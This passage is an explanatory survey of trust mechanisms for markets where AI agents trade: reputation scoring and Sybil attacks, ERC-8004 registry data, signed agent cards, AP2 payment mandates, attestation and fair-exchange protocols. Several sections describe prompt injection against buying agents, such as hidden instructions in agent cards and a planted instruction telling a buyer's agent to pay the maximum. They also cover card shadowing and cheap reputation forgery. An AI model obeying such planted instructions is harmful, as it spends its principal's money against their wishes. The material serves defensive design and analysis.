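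A long good record can protect a seller that starts to cheat. A seller with 99 good reports could defraud 25 buyers before its score fell below 80%. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of old reports each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the same seller's score falls below 80% after its second fraud. But that factor also limits an honest seller to about ten reports' worth of credit, so two mistakes or two malicious buyers can push its score below 80% too.

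The basic score counts every report equally, so three invented customers are enough to make a new seller look acceptable. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, instead weights each report by the reputation of whoever made it.

Each agent first counts its good deals minus its bad deals with every other agent, and replaces negative totals with zero. It then divides the totals by their sum, so that it hands out exactly one unit of trust however many deals it has done. An agent's score is the trust it receives, with each share multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it. Since the scores depend on one another, the program starts from a guess and recalculates until they settle. In every round it also returns a fixed share *a* of all trust to a few agents that the operator has vetted in advance. If *t* is the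 list of scores, *C* the table of trust shares and *p* the list of vetted agents, each round computes

*t* ← (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ*t* + *a**p*.

A ring of invented agents that praise only one another ends up with a score of zero, because trust starts with the vetted agents and never reaches the ring. But a cheat that has earned a little real trust can raise its score by passing that trust back and forth with an invented agent. Suppose a vetted buyer divides its trust equally between an honest seller and a cheat that has done good work so far, both sellers give the buyer good reports, and *a* is 20%. Each seller scores 0.22. If the cheat then invents a customer, and the two trust only each other, trust that enters the pair leaves only through the 20% that returns to the vetted buyer in each round. The cheat's score rises to 0.33 and the honest seller's falls to 0.12, although neither has changed how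 it treats real customers.

### Why invented customers defeat most scores

John Douceur named the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many members of a network, in a 2002 paper of that title. He argued that a network cannot rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities. A network could ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle to prove that it has its own computer, but an attacker with the power of a hundred ordinary computers can still pass as a hundred newcomers, and as many more as it likes unless everyone solves the puzzle at the same moment. A network could instead accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for, but then a few false members can vouch for more. These defences work only under conditions that Douceur considered unrealistic for large networks, such as members having nearly equal resources.

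Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked in 2005 which ways of calculating a score can withstand such an attack. They call a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports and gives no agent a special role. If a symmetric function gives agents different scores, an attacker can defeat it by inventing a copy of the entire network. The copy has the same pattern of reports as the original, so the copy of the best-rated agent scores as well as the real one. Loiseau notes that, for rankings, no such function can withstand the attack even if the attacker may add only one identity.

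Reputation functions that start from a particular buyer can do better. Under the "max-flow" rule, each agent states how many dollars it would trust every other agent with, and the buyer's trust in a seller is the largest amount that could flow to the seller through these links, with each link carrying no more than its stated amount. A cheat cannot raise its own score with extra identities, because any trust that reaches the group must still come through links from honest agents. It can still climb in the ranking by withdrawing trust that used to flow through it to rivals. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest distance from the buyer, prevents that too, because any rival that depended on the cheat's link was already further away.

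EigenTrust's vetted agents also give it a fixed starting point, but the example above shows that this isn't enough. The capacity limit on each link is what protects max-flow. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues have since worked out requirements for a stronger form of Sybil resistance than Cheng and Friedman's.

These functions lack the convenience of a single public score. Two retailers may see different scores for the same seller, and a retailer that knows nobody sees no score at all. An honest newcomer with no links gets no score either, so newcomers are still at a disadvantage, though in a different way. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe a trade-off between three aims for decentralised reputation: assessing many kinds of contribution, needing no central authority and resisting Sybils.

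### ERC-8004's three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes putting the data used to compute agents' reputation scores on public blockchains and leaving the scoring to others. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Anyone can register, and the owner can transfer the token. An owner can therefore sell a well-rated identity, along with its ratings, to a cheat.

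In the Reputation Registry, a client rates an agent by recording a number and two labels of its choice, such as "uptime" or "quality". It can add a link to a file with details, including proof that it paid. It can later revoke the report, but the record stays visible. A built-in function averages the numbers from whichever clients the reader selects. An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer, so a dishonest seller could have authorised only fake reviewers it had created. The deployed version drops both rules and bars only an agent's owner and operators from rating it. Anyone else can post whatever they like about a seller without its approval.

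The Validation Registry is meant to record verdicts from independent checkers, who might repeat the job with money at stake or supply a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. It could base an agent's reputation on checked work instead of opinion, but it was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges in its earlier draft that "Sybil attacks are still possible", and predicts that other companies will build systems for judging the reviewers.

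### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They also collected transaction costs, related x402 payments and the files that the records point to. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

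| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of forging or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
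| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file, but nearly all of some 49,000 registrations use the same stock description of a trading agent. The paper's abstract calls the endpoints "live" for the 3%, 4% and 15% of agents that look usable, but the count includes any service that a valid file declares, whether or not it responds, so the share of agents a retailer could hire may be even lower.

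Not every bulk registration is suspicious. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, as a platform signing up its users would. The updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways registration counts are inflated. Either many wallets register one agent each, which looks like an attempt to collect free tokens, or a few wallets register dozens each. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second.

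The ratings are no more reliable. Reviewers use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues, so an average across them has no meaning. The registry also accepts enormous numbers, so a single report can outweigh any number of honest ones. An attacker can move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ* with one report of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*. A translation seller with nine honest ratings averaging 20 could raise its average to 90 with one report of 720. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

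If each report were capped at 100, the seller in this example would have to invent 63 perfect ratings instead of one. On Base these would cost 17 cents in total, while a single fraud gains the seller $130. The median agent has so few ratings that one perfect score takes it past 90, so the table gives the cost of one report. Xiong and colleagues found that among agents on Base whose payments they could attribute, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one forged report. A competitor can ruin an honest seller's reputation just as cheaply, so these ratings expose buyers to fraud and sellers to blackmail.

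Few reports show any sign of a real deal. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses. Even a declared payment proof is weak evidence, because nobody checks it. The study flagged 92.6% of the reports on Base that included one, the same rate as for reports without any evidence.

### How sure the Sybil flags are

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first sent it money, then followed the chain of first funders back to its start. They treated reviewers with a common origin as a candidate group. A common origin is reasonable evidence of common control, but not proof. An exchange that pays withdrawals from one ordinary account would also be the first funder of many unrelated customers, and the method as described excludes only funders that are smart contracts. The paper gives no false positive rate. The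 method could also miss rings whose owners fund each wallet separately. The percentages are therefore rough, and the 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain represents only 45 of 76 reviewers.

The largest groups behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reports on 312 agents, and 73% of those reports gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The main method would have missed all 80 wallets because a contract had funded them.

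The purpose of the rings is less clear. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that have no registration file. Buyers can't hire an agent without one, so those reviews can't have been meant to win immediate orders. Automated reviewers may be chasing token rewards or preparing identities for later use. The pattern on Ethereum looks more like ordinary review fraud. There, flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents, but 81% of those with a valid file and a declared service. Where these agents also had unflagged reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether any buyer lost money as a result.

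The number of registrations has kept rising. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities across blockchain-based markets by October 2026. For a retailer, that figure is best read as a measure of how cheap registration is.

### Repairs, and what they would cost a cheat

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and incorporated its comments into the paper. The two groups agree on much of what is wrong. The standard was never meant to supply a finished score, and according to its text, readers should choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the promised systems for judging reviewers do not yet exist. At least one project, Helixa, computes its own score for agents on Base, but this score protects only buyers who use it.

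The proposed repairs include a standard test for whether an agent is live, fixed units and ranges for each label, a median or trimmed mean in place of the average, and a limit on how much one reviewer can contribute. These changes would make scores readable and stop absurd numbers from deciding them, but they wouldn't stop an attacker with many names. Ten invented reviewers giving 100 would outvote the nine honest ones in the example above, at a cost of less than three cents on Base.

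Requiring a verified payment behind every report would help more, though a seller can pay itself through invented customers and lose only the platform's commission. With a 5% commission, three fake $200 orders cost $30 and raise a new seller's Beta score to 80%, after which it can commit a fraud that gains $130. The commission would have to be about 22% to make even one fraud unprofitable, and honest sellers would pay it too. Xiong and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to post stakes that grow with their influence, and capping the combined influence of reviewers funded from the same source. The cap would also limit honest reviewers who use the same exchange, and a careful attacker could avoid it by using several exchanges.

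Developers in the discussion thread for *ERC-8004* have proposed that sellers back their ratings with money. In one design, AgentBond, an agent locks up a deposit before taking a job and forfeits the deposit to the client if it fails. Its score depends on completed and disputed jobs instead of opinions. A separate proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would link an agent's identities on different chains so that penalties follow it from one to another. This addresses a gap, since Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the same agents' scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base, but a cheat can still leave its next identity unlinked.

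AgentValve applies the max-flow idea to payments. Agents extend trust to one another in dollar amounts, and a contract allows a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The contract reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the order. A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller equal to the value of the order. A bad report destroys the reserved trust. At any moment, honest buyers can therefore lose no more than the total trust that honest agents have extended to cheats, however many identities the cheats invent. In simulations with up to 10,000 invented identities, losses stayed within that limit.

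A malicious buyer could pay through honest agents and then file false complaints to destroy their trust links. AgentValve limits the damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid to honest sellers.

A new seller gets its first trust by paying the system a non-refundable fee of the same amount. To be eligible for one $200 order, the translation seller would pay $200. If it then spent $20 producing a worthless translation, it would lose $20 overall, so cheating repeatedly under new names would no longer be profitable. But a seller can also build up trust through good conduct and exploit it later. After good $200 orders from ten different buyers, honest agents would have up to $2,200 at risk with the seller, and it could take all of it at once. The contract limits the loss but doesn't make honesty the better choice for the seller at that point.

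Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21. That is negligible on a $200 translation order but would use up much of a 26-cent x402 payment. For the translation order, the entry fee is a bigger burden, because an honest newcomer also has to pay the $200 fee and needs four orders to earn it back.

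## Proving who an agent is and what it may do

Reputation is weak protection in these markets, largely because a new name costs a fraction of a cent. Some people would fix this before anything else by requiring every agent to show which person or firm is responsible for it. A cheat could then not return under a new name within the hour, and a cheated buyer would know whom to sue. A program can check an agent's identity in well under a second without judging the goods.

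Payment networks have a more immediate reason to verify agents. Online shops have long treated automated visitors as likely fraudsters, and according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, legitimate purchases by agents often look like the behaviour that older fraud filters block. A shop that can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's has to accept or refuse both. Google focuses on the buyer's side and wants proof that the customer authorised the purchase.

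*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, an identifier linked to information such as safety certificates. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the login standards that already let one website act for a user on another. One token would identify the user, a second would identify the agent, and a third would record what the user allows the agent to do.

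"Identity" here covers four proofs. The translation seller's agent might prove that it controls a certain cryptographic key, that its principal authorized it to act, that an outside issuer vouches for some fact about it, or that a particular program is running on its machine. An agent can prove any one of these and fail to prove the others.

### Signed cards and signed requests

Control of a key is the simplest thing to prove. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to create a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and forging one without the private key is infeasible. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but identifying the signer requires other evidence.

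A2A lets sellers sign their agent cards but doesn't require it. To sign, the seller removes the signature field and most fields left at their default values, puts the rest into a standard order so that every computer produces the same text, and signs the result. It attaches the signature, a label for the key and, optionally, a web address where others can fetch the public key. The retailer's agent rebuilds the text, gets the key and checks the signature.

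The signature check stops anyone from altering a signed card unnoticed if the original signature is left in place. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fraudster copies a trusted agency's card and changes only the address to which buyers send their orders. The agency's signature doesn't match the altered card, but the fraudster can replace that signature with its own and give the web address of its own public key. Every step of the check then succeeds. To detect the fraud, the retailer's agent must already know which key belongs to the agency, and A2A provides no standard registry where it could look that up.

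The web's existing certificates help a little. A2A has a standard location for cards on a firm's own website, and a certificate proves that the server controls that domain. That is enough for a retailer that knows the agency's correct domain, but it doesn't protect one that found a lookalike through a search. A correctly signed card can also contain hidden instructions to the model that reads it, so Ghumare advises treating every card as untrusted input.

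Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, adds the missing registry for shopping agents. Visa approves an agent and lists its public key. When the agent visits a shop, it signs parts of its web request. The shop's server reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent also sends whether it intends to browse or buy, along with data showing whether its customer already has an account with the shop, and can include payment details.

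The signing method builds on Web Bot Auth, a proposal for identifying automated visitors. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses this proposal. Shops used to recognise such visitors by their network address and the name their software gave, both easy to fake. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that each signed request is valid only for a limited time and that a thief who records one can't reuse it. The underlying method was still a draft when IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) appeared in June.

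Visa's scheme mainly protects shops from buyers' agents. In the translation deal, it would let the retailer's agent show that Visa had approved it, but the seller would prove nothing in return. Signatures on the seller's messages fill part of that gap. *Message Signatures*, from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), defines signatures that prevent outsiders from impersonating a participant, altering its messages or resending old ones. Like A2A's signed cards, they guard against a stranger pretending to be the seller, but not against a dishonest seller.

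### From the principal's instruction to the payment

Because developers can't yet prevent prompt injection, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how to limit what a buyer's agent can do once someone has tricked it.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing manager wants the agent to buy the translations for up to $250 while she is away. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one describing acceptable goods and sellers and one describing acceptable payments. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional code with no language model. The manager reads the terms there and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

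The agent then negotiates, and the seller signs an order for the translations at $200. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The hashes tie the payment to this order and the closed mandates to the open ones, so nobody can attach the manager's approval to a different purchase. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token that works only for this order. The seller and its payment processor make their own checks and return signed receipts.

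| Document | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who checks it before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The manager, through the trusted surface | Acceptable goods and sellers | The seller |
| Open payment mandate | The manager, through the trusted surface | Limits on amount, payee and dates | Credential provider and payment processor |
| Order | The seller | Goods and price | The seller, against the checkout mandate |
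| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | Approval of this order | The seller |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | Amount and payee for this order | Credential provider and payment processor |

If a seller tricked the agent into agreeing to pay $2,000, the credential provider would refuse. The manager's conditions about the goods are less secure because the seller checks them. A dishonest seller can skip that check and take the money, provided the payment is within the limits. Doing so would leave signed evidence of the mismatch, but that helps only if someone later acts on it.

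The protocol also cannot express the retailer's most important condition, that a second person will review the texts. Its standard constraints identify goods by item number, and none covers such a review. Developers may define new constraints, but each needs an algorithm to evaluate it, and no algorithm can confirm at the time of payment that a review will happen later. A verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed, and the seller can then ask the manager to approve the order herself.

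Other limits depend on careful programming. An agent could try to use the same open mandate for two orders of $200. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt, but leaves much of the enforcement to conventional code inside the agent's own software. Credential providers and processors may refuse overlapping payments but don't have to. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read cents as dollars would turn a $250 limit into $25,000.

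Someone also has to vouch for the trusted surface. In one arrangement, a bank or other issuer gives the manager a credential that she uses to sign mandates for any agent she uses. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on her behalf, and the seller trusts that the company really asked her. The second is simpler to set up, but every seller then has to decide which agent companies to trust.

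Authority becomes harder to trace when agents hire other agents. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation, and that request can travel up a chain of agents to a human. Ghumare warns that every agent in the chain can read a credential sent back through it, so the credential should travel by a separate, secure route.

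These schemes may yet merge. According to the FIDO Alliance, Mastercard developed the Verifiable Intent framework with Google, made it compatible with AP2, and contributed it alongside AP2.

### Facts that somebody else vouches for

A mandate shows what the retailer's agent may do. The retailer also wants to know about the seller, for example whether it employs qualified Polish translators. The seller could support this claim with a verifiable credential, which is a statement about someone that an issuer signs and others can check cryptographically. Here the issuer could be the translators' association.

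AP2 uses a format called SD-JWT. The association first checks the seller's papers in its usual way. It then adds random characters to each fact about the firm, such as its name, languages or number of reviewers, and hashes each result separately. It signs the list of hashes together with the seller's public key, and gives the seller the signed list, the facts and the random characters.

The seller can now reveal some facts and hide others, which is called selective disclosure. To show that it employs Polish reviewers without disclosing how many, it sends the signed list, the one relevant fact and the random characters that go with it. The retailer's agent hashes the fact and the characters together and looks for the result in the list. Because the seller withholds the random characters for the other facts, the agent cannot work out the number of reviewers by hashing every plausible number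 until one matches.

The retailer's agent also sends a fresh random number, which the seller signs with its private key. The signature proves that the seller is the firm the association issued the credential to, so a fraudster cannot simply display another firm's certificate. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an IETF draft from February, would bring the same method to A2A cards, so an agent could prove some of its listed abilities and keep others private.

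An issuer must also be able to revoke a credential. In a common design, it publishes a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each credential, and changes a credential's digit to revoke it. Buyers download the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which seller they are checking. But they usually reuse their copy for some time, and it may be out of date. If buyers refresh the list once an hour, a seller that takes a $200 order every minute can collect up to another $12,000 after its credential is revoked.

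### Proving which program is running

Even a well-known firm can change its agent's instructions from one order to the next. Remote attestation lets a machine prove which program it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts inside the protected area, the chip computes a hash of its code. The retailer's agent sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number, the hash and a public key the program has just created. The agent checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the chip's own software is up to date and that the hash matches a program somebody has inspected. It can then encrypt its messages with the new public key, so only that program can read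 them.

A matching hash is useful only if somebody knows how the program behaves. With a language model, the hash would need to cover the model, its instructions and the surrounding code, and even then nobody can predict everything the model will write. The program may also receive false information. If the seller's software reports a text as reviewed whenever an employee ticks a box, attestation proves that the software works this way, but not that the employee read the text.

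The hardware has repeatedly been weaker than intended. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by exploiting flaws in processor design and by physically tampering with machines. Manufacturers then fixed many of the design flaws with updates, but updates may not prevent tampering. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a machine could recover secret keys from recent protected systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD don't design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

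That weakness is serious in commerce because the seller may have physical access to the machine. If a stolen attestation key let the seller pass off any program as an honest one, eight translation frauds at $130 each would cover the cost of $1,000 of equipment. Running the program at a large cloud company denies the seller physical access, but the retailer then has to trust the cloud company.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data it used, and it doesn't require trust in hardware. A seller that offers translations by a particular AI model would first publish a commitment to the model, a short value that fixes its internal numbers, or parameters, without disclosing them. After each translation, the seller's computer expresses the model's calculation as a very large system of equations and produces a proof that it knows a solution. The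 retailer's agent checks the proof against the original text, the translation and the commitment. A seller that promised an expensive model and used a cheap one could not produce a valid proof.

Such proofs can be checked quickly but take much longer to make. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu and colleagues took less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a 2019 model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 product descriptions would take 250 hours on a graphics processor. At $2 an hour, they would cost $500, two and a half times the price of the order. Costs have probably fallen since, though the leading models are much larger than the ones in these tests.

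Kang and Diponegoro note that ERC-8004's planned validation registry could record either kind of evidence. Neither kind shows that a translation is good, since the right model can still mistranslate a sentence.

### Revealing a secret without losing it

Attested hardware is also useful in bargaining over ideas. A buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it and may have no reason to pay afterward, a problem Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Non-disclosure agreements are the usual answer, but they are hard to enforce, particularly against a program in another country.

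*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor and an investor who each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The inventor could develop the idea alone but would earn more with the investor's help. Inside the environment, the inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent assesses it, and the two bargain. If they agree, the program releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it erases everything, and the investor learns only that there was no deal.

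Suppose an idea is worth $40,000 to the inventor alone and $100,000 with the investor. Without protection, an investor who has seen the idea can copy it, so the inventor keeps it secret and the two forgo a joint gain of $60,000. With protection, the inventor can safely reveal everything. If they split the gain equally, the investor pays $70,000 and each side gains $30,000. Stephenson and colleagues show that full disclosure is then the equilibrium.

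The result holds only for ideas worth less than a buyer would expect to lose by breaking into the hardware. Cheap physical attacks lower this limit. Above it, the buyer has a reason to try breaking in, so the inventor does best to reveal only part of the idea, which still leaves both sides better off than complete secrecy.

The agents also have to judge the idea properly. Stephenson and colleagues allow for mistakes and find that most of the gains remain if the buyer's agent has a spending cap and the seller's agent must refuse offers below a minimum price. These limits would also reduce the damage if the inventor hid an instruction in the description of the idea telling the buyer's agent to pay the maximum.

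The translation seller could use the same arrangement for its finished files. The retailer's agent would read all 1,000 inside the protected area, then either pay $200 and receive them or leave without them. A seller that had spent $20 on gibberish would not be paid, as long as the agent could recognise the gibberish. The agent still could not tell that the seller had skipped the second review, because it would see only the finished texts and not how the seller produced them.

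A protected program on such hardware could also serve as the confidential intermediary in the revelation principle, and the retailer could give it the $250 limit without revealing it to the seller. The method works for an idea or a file because the other side's agent can inspect the thing itself, but nobody can inspect a reservation price. Either side could therefore give the program a false limit, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem still applies.

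### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the translation seller passes every test. Its card has the right signature, the association vouches for its Polish reviewers, its agent runs the program it is supposed to run, and the retailer's agent holds a valid mandate. The seller then skips the second review and saves $40. Every signature remains valid because the seller is the firm it claims to be and does employ reviewers, but it lied about what they would do with this order.

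The association may also have certified a cheat by mistake, for example one that showed it forged diplomas or hired two qualified translators for the week of the inspection. A credential's value depends on how often such tricks work. The retailer breaks even on a $200 order when 80% of certified sellers are honest. If half of all sellers are honest and the association certifies all the honest ones, it must turn away at least three in four cheats to reach that level. An association that earns a fee from every firm it certifies has some reason to be less strict than that.

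Finally, the seller can mislead an agent that is authorised to buy. For example, the seller could persuade the retailer's agent that an automatic spelling check counts as the second review. The payment would still go through, because the manager authorised a purchase of up to $250 and the agent agreed to $200. Her mandate caps the loss at $250 but doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

Identity checks work best against cheats who rely on many names. A check that ties every agent to a separately registered company could raise the cost of a new name to the $130 needed to deter them. It would do less to deter an established firm that is about to close, or one that cheats only where buyers rarely notice.

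### What the checks reveal, and to whom

Buyers give up some privacy when their agents prove who they are. If an agent uses the same key everywhere, sellers can combine their records into a history of what its principal buys. Selective disclosure lets the agent withhold some of the facts in a credential, but sellers can still link purchases through the key and the issuer's signature, which are the same each time. Issuers can make this tracking harder by issuing many single-use copies of a credential, each with a different key, but then they have more to manage.

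A mandate can also reveal a buyer's bargaining position. AP2 keeps the manager's $250 limit out of the mandate the seller receives, but the seller's payment processor sees the limit, and AP2 allows one company to be both seller and processor. That company would see the limit only after signing the order at $200, so it couldn't raise the price of that order, but it could ask for $250 on the next one.

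Registries also concentrate power. If shops admit only agents on Visa's list, Visa decides which developers may sell shopping agents, and a small developer or a person running their own agent could be shut out of most shops. AP2's approach of limiting what any agent can do is more open, although sellers still have to choose whose trusted surfaces to accept.

All of these proofs depend on cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures now in use, and in August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand such an attack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported a separate problem in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects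 the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

The examples in AP2's documentation sign mandates with ES256, an older algorithm outside the post-quantum standards, and A2A's specification gives it as an example for signing cards. A large quantum computer could break ES256, but the joint statement doesn't specify whether the newly found weaknesses affect it. Both protocols label each signature with the algorithm used, which should make ES256 easier to replace, but every wallet, shop and agent that checks the signatures would have to support the new algorithm.

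## Holding the money until the goods arrive

A seller with perfect credentials can still take the $200 and send nothing. Escrow holds the money until the goods arrive. With escrow, a seller that spends $20 on worthless translations and is caught loses $20 instead of making $180. Escrow also protects the seller, which can see before starting work that the retailer has deposited the $200 and can't quietly take it back. Since neither side can take both the money and the goods, strangers need to know very little about each other to trade.

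Somebody still has to notice that the translations are worthless. Once they do, escrow guarantees the $200 refund. By the earlier deterrence condition, this makes honesty more profitable than fraud if the chance of exposure is at least 65%.

### Why two parties can't manage alone

Suppose the two agents try to swap a signed payment for the files without outside help. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) quotes N. Asokan's definition of a fair exchange, which requires that at the end either each side has the item it expected or neither has learned anything more about the other's item. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no deterministic procedure (one that leaves nothing to chance) can guarantee a fair exchange between two people signing a contract.

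The argument follows the messages one at a time. Neither side can obtain the other's item on its own before the first message, and both can after the last. Each message gives new information only to its recipient, so one side must gain that ability before the other, and it can then stop answering. Encrypting the files or adding more rounds only changes which message gives it that ability. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 by relating fair exchange to the problem of getting computers to agree when one of them may crash, which was already known to be unsolvable if messages can take arbitrarily long.

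Two parties can still limit their losses by splitting the payment. The retailer could pay 20 cents for each of the 1,000 files as it arrives, so that neither side ever risks more than 20 cents. Coinbase charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first 1,000 each month, so the fees would be at most a dollar, plus the blockchain's own charges. This works well for small, separate services but less well for a catalogue that is useless until complete. The retailer's agent must also judge each file before paying for the next.

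### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

In the simplest solution, both sides send their items to a trusted third party, who swaps them. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because the third party has to work on every exchange. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed an "optimistic" alternative in 1997, in which the two sides deal directly and turn to the third party only if one of them stops cooperating.

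*Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) analyses a version by Guilin Wang that needs only three messages. Adapted to the translation order, it would run as follows:

1. The seller sends the files, encrypted with a key, along with a copy of the key that only the third party can unlock.
2. The retailer sends back a signed payment.
3. The seller sends the key, and the retailer opens the files.

If the key never comes, the retailer takes the locked copy to the third party, who opens it. If the payment never comes, the seller asks the third party to cancel. The third party acts on whichever request arrives first and tells the other side the result. A dishonest seller might cancel and then try to cash the signed payment, so whoever honours that payment must first check for a cancellation.

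The third party also needs some power over the other two. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) assumes the third party has enough leverage to force a reluctant side to finish, which is a strong assumption when that side is an anonymous program in another country. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, avoids this problem because it already has the money. Designs described as needing no third party usually use such a contract as the third party, so they don't contradict the impossibility result.

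All this guarantees only that the key opens the files. The exchange still counts as fair if the retailer pays $200 and the files contain gibberish.

### Paying for a proof

For some digital goods, a program can confirm that the contents are right before any money moves. Gregory Maxwell described the idea, now called a zero-knowledge contingent payment, in 2011. The seller encrypts the good, publishes a hash of the key, and gives the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that the key matching that hash will decrypt the good into something that passes an agreed test. The buyer locks its payment in a contract that pays whoever reveals the key before a deadline. When the seller reveals the key to collect the payment, the buyer uses it to decrypt the good. If the seller misses the deadline, the buyer gets its money back.

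Maxwell made the first such purchase in 2016, paying 0.1 bitcoin for the solution to a sudoku puzzle. A sudoku suits the method because its solution is hard to find but easy to check. In that version, the buyer prepared the proof system's settings, and in 2017 researchers showed that a dishonest buyer could choose settings that made the proof leak part of the solution. Sun, Xiong and colleagues note in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) that later repairs also have known attacks.

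FairSwap, which Stefan Dziembowski, Lisa Eckey and Sebastian Faust published in 2018, avoids the computationally demanding proof. The seller commits in advance to the encrypted file and to every step of the calculation that checks it. The buyer locks its payment, the seller reveals the key, and the buyer runs the check on its own computer. If the file fails the check, the buyer points the contract to one step that came out wrong. The contract recalculates only that step and refunds the buyer, so settling a dispute takes little computation even when the file is very large.

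*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to services that agents buy by the thousand. Its design relies on the attested hardware described earlier and on a signature that stays incomplete until someone adds a secret number. Anyone who sees the finished signature can work out the number. If the number also unlocks the result, the seller can't take the payment without handing over the result. The prototype handled 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about a third of a second. But the paper doesn't address attacks that extract secrets from the hardware, and like other uses of attestation, the design can't show that a translation is good.

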